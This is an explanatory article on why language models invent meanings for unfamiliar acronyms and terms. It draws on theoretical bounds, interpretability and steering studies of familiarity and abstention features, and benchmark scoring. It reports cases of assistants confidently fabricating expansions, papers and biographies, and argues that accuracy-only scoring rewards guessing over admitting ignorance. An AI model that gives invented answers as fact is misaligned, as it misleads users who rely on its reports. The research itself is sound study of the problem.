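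The effect was strong at the last token of the drug's name in the early-middle layers, roughly the second to the tenth of 32. In later layers, it moved to the last token of the whole question, just before the model answers. Copying activity from a name with only a real stem had little effect. Qwen gave similar results.

The researchers also found a single direction of activity in layer 8 that affected OLMo's answers. Weakening it made OLMo switch to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names that it had strongly favoured as real. Strengthening it caused the opposite switch for 76% of the names that OLMo had strongly rejected. Changing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the activity helps cause the answer, at least in a model with 7 billion weights.

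Mo and colleagues tested only drug names, so their findings may not apply to acronyms. Drug names have standard parts that indicate a class, whereas a letter in an acronym only limits a word's spelling.

### Why training keeps these inferences

Inferring a term's meaning from its form often gives the right answer. According to *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, the best current models recover users' abbreviated phrases with up to 88% accuracy. Most drugs whose names end in "-cillin" are penicillins, and a doctor who came across an unfamiliar one would also assume it was a penicillin.

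Pretraining reinforces any pattern that helps predict the next token. When a drug name ending in "-cillin" first appears in the training text, the model has learned nothing about that drug, but the ending makes words about bacterial infection more probable, and those words usually follow. Made-up names such as "dimicillin" hardly ever occur in real text, so the model is trained on almost no cases where the inference fails.

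The order in which OLMo learns fits this account. Mo and colleagues examined versions of the model saved during training. OLMo learned the link between an affix and its drug class before it learned specific information about the drugs it recognises only by their whole name.

### Questions that almost any name can fit

Models can also produce a plausible answer when a name gives them little to work with, because the question itself limits the possible answers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* using SyntHal, a test of 3,000 questions about invented people, companies, places and other things. For example, when asked which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to, one model answered "Scorpius".

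Inside a model, a name corresponds to a long list of numbers, or vector. For some kinds of question, one fixed calculation converts the vector of almost any subject into something close to the vector of the right answer. If s is the subject's vector, the calculation is

ô = Ws + b

where ô is the predicted answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. A relation that fits this formula well is called linear. "Is in the country" is an example, while "has as its chief executive" fits much less well. Lu and colleagues estimated W and b from real examples, then measured on other examples how much closer the formula came to the direction of the correct answer than the subject's own vector did.

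Linear relations may encourage fabrication because a linear formula gives a result for any vector, including that of an invented name. Consistent with this, across 15 relations, the more linear a relation was, the more often models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four main models. When models gave wrong answers about real subjects, their answers to questions about linear relations were also more often of the right type, such as a real country instead of an invented one.

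The evidence is only correlational, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Linear relations also tend to have fewer possible answers, which makes guessing easier. When the researchers controlled for one measure of how many answers are in common use, the link stayed positive but was no longer statistically significant. How often models invented answers depended heavily on the instructions. Qwen 2.5 invented answers to 87% of the questions when told to reply with a short phrase, and to none when told to answer only if it knew.

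"Stands for" is not among the 15 relations, nor among the 47 in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, so these studies don't show whether it is linear. It may not be. In the 2023 work, relations whose answers are names of people or companies fitted the formula worst, possibly because there are so many such names, and acronyms have an enormous range of expansions too. If "stands for" is not linear, the hypothesis predicts more abstention, but the letters of an acronym give the model another way to build an answer. A model may have done something similar with a different relation that fits the formula poorly. When asked who the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin was, it answered "Salomon Menuhin". Lu and colleagues, who report the example, found no publicly known person of that name, but the surname matches the one in the question.

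## Why rare terms are hard to learn from text

A model relies on the form of a term's name when its training text contained little about the term. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining leads models to make false statements about some kinds of fact even if all the training text is true. The argument starts with the task of judging whether a finished statement is valid, which is easier than writing a valid one.

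### From judging statements to writing them

Many statements that expand an acronym are plausible, such as "BVI stands for blade vortex interaction" and "BVI stands for boundary value problem". A few are valid and the rest are errors. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, gives each statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that labels statements above a threshold probability as valid and the others as errors. Half of the statements used to test this classifier come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random.

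The theorem links the judge's mistakes to the errors that the model writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training distribution that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

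Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all the errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it writes. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that tenth must be errors, because valid statements are far fewer than errors and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore writes errors at least about a fifth of the time, although the judge gets only a tenth of the test wrong.

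Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the weights to improve predictions. If too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, raising all the probabilities there by the same factor would improve its predictions.

### Facts that appear once

How often the judge fails depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls such facts arbitrary. In its mathematical model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from equally likely candidates, independently of the answers to other questions.

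For these facts, the bound depends on the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a base model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong candidates for any question.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the training text expands acronyms 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about acronyms it expands only once. The singleton rate is then 0.20. If every acronym has 125,000 candidate expansions, as in the helicopter example of the previous section, 2/m is negligible, and the term with N is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong expansion at least 18.5% of the time. With only one million statements and the same singleton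 rate, the term with N grows to 0.118, and the minimum drops to about 8%. The paper's own illustration, in which 20% of birthday facts appear once and the model errs on at least 20%, leaves out these corrections.

The 18.5% is a share of questions, not of acronyms. It is based on the assumption that people ask about each acronym as often as it appears in the training source, so a common acronym counts many times. The other assumptions are that all the training statements are true and that each acronym has a single correct expansion, which is no easier to guess than the other candidates.

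The bound is close to the best possible. The paper describes a calibrated method whose error rate, with these numbers, would be at most slightly above 20%.

#### Why singletons matter

The number of facts that appear only once in a text indicates how many facts it has missed. Suppose a reader lists 100 mentions of acronyms, and 20 of them are of acronyms that occur only once on the list. If the reader crosses out one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that its acronym appears nowhere else on the list. The next mention the reader meets is much like the one crossed out, so the chance that its acronym is new is also about 20%. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, called the Good–Turing estimate, in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

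The errors come from the roughly 20% of questions that involve acronyms the training text never expanded. A calibrated base model answers these about as often as the text answers similar questions, and its answers are almost always wrong because thousands of expansions are equally likely. The model may have memorised the singletons, so it need not get those wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected the estimate to hallucination. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about what a named person ate for lunch, where and why. The 2025 paper added questions and the option to say "I don't know" to their version. Kalai and Vempala also point out that as a collection grows, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same in many kinds of data, so more text of the same kind may not lower the bound.

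Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple language models, which pick each word from the previous one alone, on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. A singleton rate of 100% would by itself predict a larger share of false statements, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

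They then trained four older language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training made the smallest model overconfident about those people and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. The results support the theory's general direction, but Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, and no experiment covered a modern model's full pretraining.

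### How well acronyms fit the theory

Acronyms are partly arbitrary. No rule makes BVI stand for "blade vortex interaction" instead of another phrase about rotors with the same initials, so a model has to learn the expansion from text. But the letters and the field make some phrases much more likely than others, which breaks Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all candidates are equally likely. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail for facts that are partly systematic. They also prove a version of their result that allows some unseen facts to be more likely than others, but its guarantee weakens as the facts become easier to guess.

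In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) adapt the theory to facts of this intermediate kind. They separate unseen statements that the training data make plausible from arbitrary falsehoods. If γ (gamma) is the share of a model's plausible new statements that are true, the model produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for every false one. In the example above, a model that guessed 40% of the unseen acronyms correctly would produce two right expansions for every three wrong ones, and its errors would fall from about 20% of all questions to about 12%. The 40% is only an illustration, because the researchers did not test acronyms. They tested their theory on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, where training data with more singletons led to more correct new answers.

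The theory also does not fully fit acronyms, because many have several correct expansions. The right one may depend on context that the question leaves out, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that its definition of error does not cover such cases. The bound also does not cover made-up terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", because it applies to questions that resemble the training data.

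### Counting medical jargon in training text

*Diagnosing our datasets*, the source of the "PAC" figures in the previous section, estimated how often medical abbreviations occur in three public collections of training text. It introduced MedLingo, a test of 100 questions about jargon from hospital discharge notes, each with very little context. It also used 5,887 snippets from CASI, an older collection of clinical acronyms.

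The researchers counted documents that contained both the abbreviation and its expansion, because an abbreviation alone can be ambiguous. "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. GPT-4o then checked a sample of up to 500 of these documents, and the researchers multiplied the total by the share that used the abbreviation in the medical sense. If 10,000 documents contained both and 150 of a sample of 500 passed the check, the estimate would be 3,000. For MedLingo, they also made an estimate from documents that used the abbreviation in the right sense without necessarily spelling it out, and kept the larger of the two.

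On CASI, models were more accurate on expansions that occurred more often, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Raw counts gave weaker correlations (0.44 to 0.66). A model's accuracy correlated no more closely with counts from its own training text than with counts from the other collections, probably because all three draw on similar web pages. The counts are therefore a more reliable measure of how common a term is online than of what a particular model learned from.

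Hospital jargon is often rare online. The correlation between an abbreviation's frequency in the discharge notes and its frequency in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, was only 0.15, which is not statistically significant. Every tested model with public training text failed on the following abbreviations:

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Estimated documents in Dolma | Occurrences in hospital notes |
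|---|---|---|---|
| MMM | moist mucous membrane | 1 | 168,801 |
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| NC | normocephalic | 50 | 114,379 |
| HLD | hyperlipidemia | 1,393 | 74,585 |
| cc | chief complaint | 2,740 | 29,932 |

The singleton argument can explain failures on MMM and HKS, but it hardly explains those on HLD or "cc". Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, and suggest that limited capacity is another cause of such errors. The results for the LLaMA models fit that suggestion. All four were trained on the same collection, but accuracy on MedLingo rose from 54% with 7 billion weights to 71% with 65 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024 whose training text is not public, reached 96%, so the questions can be answered.

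Extra training on relevant text also helps. MeLLaMA, a version of LLaMA 2 with 13 billion weights, was trained further on medical articles and on notes from the hospital database used to build MedLingo. It scored 84%, compared with 61% for the model it builds on. Two versions of Meditron, trained further on articles and clinical guidelines but no hospital notes, gained 8 and 13 points over their LLaMA 2 counterparts. The notes probably account for some of MeLLaMA's larger gain, but the comparison is rough because the models differ in size and starting accuracy.

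The study searched the training text for documents that support twelve disputed medical claims, and found many. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 31% of those on vaccines and autism supported a link, as did 61% of those on fluoride and cancer. Four general models supported such claims in 10% of their answers when asked directly whether there was evidence, and in 31% when the question took the claim for granted ("How does X cause Y?"). The study did not count wrong expansions, but models could learn them from text in the same way, as probably happened with "port out, starboard home".

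### One acronym, several meanings

When an acronym has several meanings, a language model tends to favor the one that is most common in its training text. Before the researchers balanced CASI, "PT" in its snippets meant physical therapy 452 times, prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test) 22 times, posterior tibial 21 times and prothrombin once. A model trained only on these snippets and given no context would assign "physical therapy" a probability of about 91%.

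Context has to overcome that advantage. Physical therapy starts about 20 times as likely as prothrombin time. If the surrounding words are ten times as common in passages about prothrombin time, physical therapy is still about twice as likely. That estimate is sound, since two out of three such passages would be about physical therapy. But software that always takes the most probable token would write "physical therapy" every time and get every such passage about prothrombin time wrong.

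This competition may explain why some expansions are hard to learn even though they are not especially rare. "ASA" for aminosalicylic acid occurred in an estimated 2,630 documents, but the two smaller LLaMA models never gave that expansion and the largest gave it only 33% of the time. The study does not report what they answered instead, but ASA is also a common abbreviation for aspirin. "AMA" for advanced maternal age occurred in an estimated 844 documents. The smaller models never expanded it correctly, but the largest did so 94% of the time, so a larger model can sometimes learn to use the context.

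### Terms newer than the training text

Developers stop collecting training text at a date called the training cutoff, so the text contains no terms coined later. C4, one of the three collections in *Diagnosing our datasets*, predates the pandemic and contains no mention of "COVID".

The singleton rate does not count terms newer than the training data. The Good–Turing estimate requires new statements to come from the same source as the old ones, and Kalai and Vempala likewise assume a world that does not change. They treat outdated training data as a separate cause of false statements, so errors on new terms add to those the bound predicts.

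A training cutoff can also leave a model with an old meaning of a term. In text from 2015, "LLM" nearly always refers to a law degree, so a model trained on that text would confidently give a wrong answer to a question that used "LLM" to mean "large language model".

### Does the bound apply to chat assistants?

The theory concerns only base models that match their training distribution, whereas people use assistants that have had further training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Further training can make δ large, and then the inequality guarantees nothing. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Santosh Vempala said that further training could in principle reduce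 the hallucination rate to zero.

However, poor calibration alone does not prevent fabrication. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that if a model has any chance of producing statements that are not in its training data, it will almost certainly produce some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can avoid this by repeating only what it has seen. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it applies only partly to acronyms, for the reasons given above.

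A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and declines the rest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives both examples, but argues that such systems fail at predicting text, which is what pretraining trains a model to do. People who write about an acronym usually know what it means, so "stands for" is seldom followed by an admission of ignorance. Even if the training data include some abstentions, the bound still holds for a calibrated base model.

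The model therefore has to learn to abstain mainly from later training, which the same paper argues often rewards guessing instead. Unless that training includes the missing definitions, it can only change how the model responds to terms it has not learned. To abstain on those terms and still answer questions about familiar ones, the model needs an internal signal that distinguishes the two.

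## How a model registers whether it knows a name

In several language models, part of the internal activity depends on whether the model can recall facts about a name, at least for the names of people, films and places. Changing this familiarity signal changes whether the model answers.

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to read a model's internal activity. Probes are simple classifiers trained to predict something from that activity, such as whether a name is real. Sparse autoencoders describe the activity at each token as a small number of active "features" out of many thousands, each with its own direction. To test whether a feature or direction affects the output, researchers add that direction to the model's activity, or subtract it, while the model runs. This is called steering.

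Most papers on the subject call abstention "refusal", the word they also use when a model declines a harmful request.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

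They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names. A hypothetical feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that worked for any kind of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds.

The best features were in the middle layers. A known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature responds to misspellings and to unfamiliar combinations of ordinary words. This matters for technical terms because made-up ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", also combine real words. The feature was also active more often on 283 songs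 released after the models' training cutoff, so it responds to real names too.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, but they steered the chat version, which has learned to abstain. Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that direction from its weights made it abstain much less often. Gemma also declined to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James when the unknown-name direction was added. Adding the known-name direction instead made it describe a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

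On average, though, the known-name direction reduced abstention only slightly, and steering had weaker effects in the two larger models. The steering vectors were also about twice the size of the model's own activity in those layers, so the experiments show what the directions can do but not how much they normally contribute.

The signal also affects recall. In later layers, certain attention heads attend to the name and carry facts about it to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to those names.

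Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor way to read the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know…?", Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted that preference only slightly.

### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's 2024 commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They mapped how features strengthen or suppress one another on a given prompt, then tested the map by steering.

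Outside the chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is made up, but the sentence obviously continues with a sport, so the model guessed one. When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name.

The chat format helps explain the difference. Haiku has "can't answer" features that receive input directly from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so it declines to answer by default. "Unknown name" features also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features. In the Batkin question, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

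If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer the Jordan question. The changes also had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the map leaves out part of the mechanism.

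#### A familiar name with a missing fact

The same account explains how a model can fabricate an answer about someone it recognises. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher who is not widely known, Haiku answered that it could not name one with confidence. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a famous AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write.

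Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, Haiku declined to answer. These features seem to have responded to the familiar name, although Haiku could not supply the fact the user wanted. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, Haiku gave the most plausible answer it could.

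This is one example from one model, and the researchers call their explanation likely. They also leave open whether Haiku has any deeper record of what it knows, or only estimates from the name whether it is likely to know the answer.

### Degrees of familiarity

The signal might be expected to vary with how well known a name is. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on twelve models, using the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, along with 240 invented names. The real names were divided into ten equal groups by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. The models came from two families trained extensively on Polish text, Bielik and PLLuM, and two general multilingual families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

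A probe read each model's activity at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model of each family, the probe scored a real name higher than an invented one 86% to 93% of the time. Spelling may explain some of this, since a program given only the letter patterns in the names scored the real one higher 79% of the time.

Among real names, the signal rose with popularity mainly in the models trained on Polish. The average correlation between the probe's score and popularity was between 0.28 and 0.57 in those seven models, but at most 0.11 in the other five. Size did not explain the difference, because the correlation stayed near zero in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Two of the PLLuM models allow a cleaner comparison because they are existing models trained further on Polish text. The extra training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36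 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. The signal can therefore reflect degrees of familiarity, but in Gemma 4 it hardly did, at least for Polish names.

A model could have the signal without using it. Gemma 4 12B abstained in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, although their internal activity also distinguished real names from invented ones. Qwen3 14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names. Gemma abstained in more than half of its answers about real people, but in only 3% of those about cities.

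#### Steering Gemma 4

Brzezinka used Gemma 4 12B to test whether familiarity affects abstention, because it was the only one of these models that abstained. The test shifted the model's activity along a "familiarity" direction, which was the difference between its average activity on well-known athletes and on obscure or invented ones. Shifting activity towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting it towards "familiar" lowered abstention on obscure or invented athletes from 73% to zero, and Gemma wrote fluent invented biographies for them. Shifts of the same size in random directions never made Gemma abstain and often made its output nonsensical.

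These large effects support the Haiku account's claim that familiarity suppresses abstention. But the test used only one model and 42 athletes of each kind, and it used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it. Brzezinka also steered the model at every token of its answer, which shows that the direction can control abstention but not that it normally does.

Another result suggests that familiarity only partly determines whether a model answers. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity signal barely predicted which ones Gemma would decline to describe. Activity in the late layers predicted this well, so something between the familiarity signal and the output must also affect whether Gemma declines.

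### Late corrections

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how that choice develops from layer to layer in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Its questions are unanswerable because they have no definite answer or come with a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information, rather than because they contain an unfamiliar name.

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token a score, and these scores determine the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention:

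Δ = z(answer) − z(abstain)

Here z is a token's score, and a positive Δ (delta) means the model leans towards answering. In one example, an unanswerable question had a Δ of 3.25, which made the highest-scoring answering token about 26 times as probable as the highest-scoring abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did register that something was missing. But Δ was still zero or higher for an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

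To find the responsible components, the researchers gave each attention head and each MLP (the other main part of a layer) an adjustable gate. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on the rest, then pushed all the gates toward open and, separately, toward closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form what the paper calls the commit–abstain circuit, which contained about 5% of the components in a typical model.

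Components that promote answering tended to act earlier than those that promote abstention. Through about the first 80% of the layers, contributions favoured answering even on questions where the model eventually abstained. The later push towards abstention was often too weak to overcome this. Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times cut unsupported answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

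Removing the components labelled as promoting answering made the model switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). These components seem to also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the label may be too narrow.

This seems to reverse the order in Haiku, where abstention comes first and familiarity has to remove it. The two accounts may be compatible, because Nguyen and colleagues measured when each component directly affects the output, while the Haiku researchers traced what activates the features. A "can't answer" feature could become active early but affect the output only through later layers. The two studies also used questions too different for a direct comparison. But the circuit adds a second explanation for fabrication. In the Karpathy example, a familiar name weakened the signal to abstain, whereas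 in these tests the signal was present but failed to overcome the push to answer.

### Models that answer by default

Qwen3 1.7B, a much smaller model, is a clearer exception to the Haiku account. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training cutoff. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147.

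All 147 abstentions were on questions about recent events, nearly all of which name a year. On the obscure questions, the model gave 102 wrong answers and never abstained. It seems to have abstained because the question named a date, not because it didn't know the answer. Kazei also searched more than 32,000 sparse features for one that marked fabricated answers and found none, though the search covered only one layer. On this evidence, Qwen3 1.7B answers by default and needs a particular cue to abstain.

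Kazei then steered the model with a direction that distinguished its abstentions from its wrong answers. Each row of the table covers 30 questions, and the pushes were roughly as large as the model's own activity:

| Original response | Pushed away from abstaining | No push | Pushed towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% abstain | 0% abstain | 30% abstain |
| Abstention | 17% abstain | 100% abstain | 100% abstain |
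| Correct answer | 93% correct | 100% correct | 57% correct |

The push towards abstaining affected the opening words more than the table suggests. It made 97% of the originally wrong answers begin like an abstention, usually with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but most of them still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with that wording, without changing its activity, had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens, and much of the rest comes from the model continuing from those words as it normally would. Pushing the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

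Models differ in whether they abstain by default. On questions about recent events that they could not answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B abstained 97.5% of the time and Qwen3 about a third of the time. Kazei suggests that later training explains the difference, because Llama's developers describe a stage that teaches the model to decline questions it would get wrong and Qwen's do not. The comparison cannot confirm this because the models differ in other ways. Kazei also groups Gemma 2 with Haiku as a model that abstains by default, but Ferrando and colleagues' results do not settle this. Gemma 2 abstained much less often without the unknown-name direction, which shows that its abstention depends on that direction but not that the direction is active by default.

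The evidence from Qwen3 1.7B has further weaknesses. The model graded its own answers, and Kazei had not checked the reference answers for the 400 questions marked unverified. A later automated check flagged 22 of these as wrong or based on a false premise. This affects the counts of right and wrong answers more than the count of abstentions, which does not depend on the reference answers.

### Other reasons to abstain

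Qwen3 can also abstain on unfamiliar names. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared 64 pairs of questions that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about the fictional "Starlight Reverie". They used the average difference in the model's activity between the paired questions as a direction for missing knowledge. In Qwen3 4B, adding this direction in the middle layers increased abstention on new questions about fictional names, and subtracting it reduced abstention. They tested only one other model, Llama 3.2 3B.

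Itai and colleagues found separate directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, which overlapped slightly with the one for missing knowledge. The overlap between missing knowledge and harmful requests was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Because of this overlap, a model can become less likely to abstain on an unknown name for reasons unrelated to the name. When asked who plays "Susie Trenton" in a film, Qwen3 4B wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character, and it expressed uncertainty in its answer. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who does not exist.

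### Familiar acronyms with unfamiliar meanings

None of these studies tested acronyms. They used names of people, places, films and songs, or general questions, and apart from Haiku, the models they steered had at most 14 billion parameters. The claims below about acronyms are therefore inferences.

A model can recognize an acronym without having learned its meaning in a particular field. "MMM", for example, is the stock-market symbol of the company 3M, so the letters probably appear many times in a model's training data. Their medical meaning, "moist mucous membrane", is almost absent from the Dolma training text. If the letters activate "known answer" features, as Karpathy's name did, they could keep the model from abstaining when asked what "MMM" means in a hospital note. The model would then give a more common meaning or build one from the letters and the topic.

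Short acronyms may be especially prone to this because people have probably used most three-letter strings for something. A long invented term such as "entermolecule chemistry" is more likely to look unfamiliar as a whole, although parts of it may still look familiar, like the real endings on invented drug names.

Whether the model answers or abstains by default would also matter. If it abstains unless it recognises something, a familiar string could be enough to cause a fabrication. A model that answers by default needs a cue to abstain, and an acronym provides no obvious one comparable to a recent year. False familiarity could also affect retrieval by leading a model to skip a search.

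Context could prevent the error. Ferrando and colleagues measure the signal at the end of the name, where a model's activity already reflects the preceding words, so a model might treat "MMM" as known in a financial report and unknown in a hospital note. In Aithal and colleagues' test, MedGemma responded that it could not determine the meaning of "SP" from one sentence, so a familiar-looking acronym does not always lead to a guess.

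A direct test would use acronyms that a model expands correctly in everyday text but wrongly in specialist text. If the "known answer" features were about equally active in both, and weakening them in the specialist text made the model decline to answer, the explanation would hold for acronyms too.

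## Why the model answers anyway, and with confidence

A familiarity signal prevents a fabrication only if the model abstains when the signal is weak. Developers can train a model to do this, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

### How test scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with an acronym test. In November 2025 they asked three chat assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the letters. One real expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the assistants said it didn't know or asked where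 the user had seen the acronym.

Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Even a random pick from the 125,000 possible helicopter phrases described earlier has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

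A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × L

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the examiner sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint says 2, which is a misprint.) A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3 by guessing under right-or-wrong scoring, but 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 under this rule, so it should abstain. With a 90% chance, it would average 0.6 and should answer.

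The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's article on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

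Most tests score models on accuracy alone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its ten-point scale may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains fabrications.

Test scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers keep the data and training methods that raise the scores. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect directly. If training rewards only correct answers, a lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again, while declining to answer never brings a reward. IBM engineer Chris Hay makes this point in the company's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*.

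The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing results from the way it is scored. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks use an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in each question, for example by telling the model that an error loses three points and an abstention loses none. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They would rather change the main benchmarks than add more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

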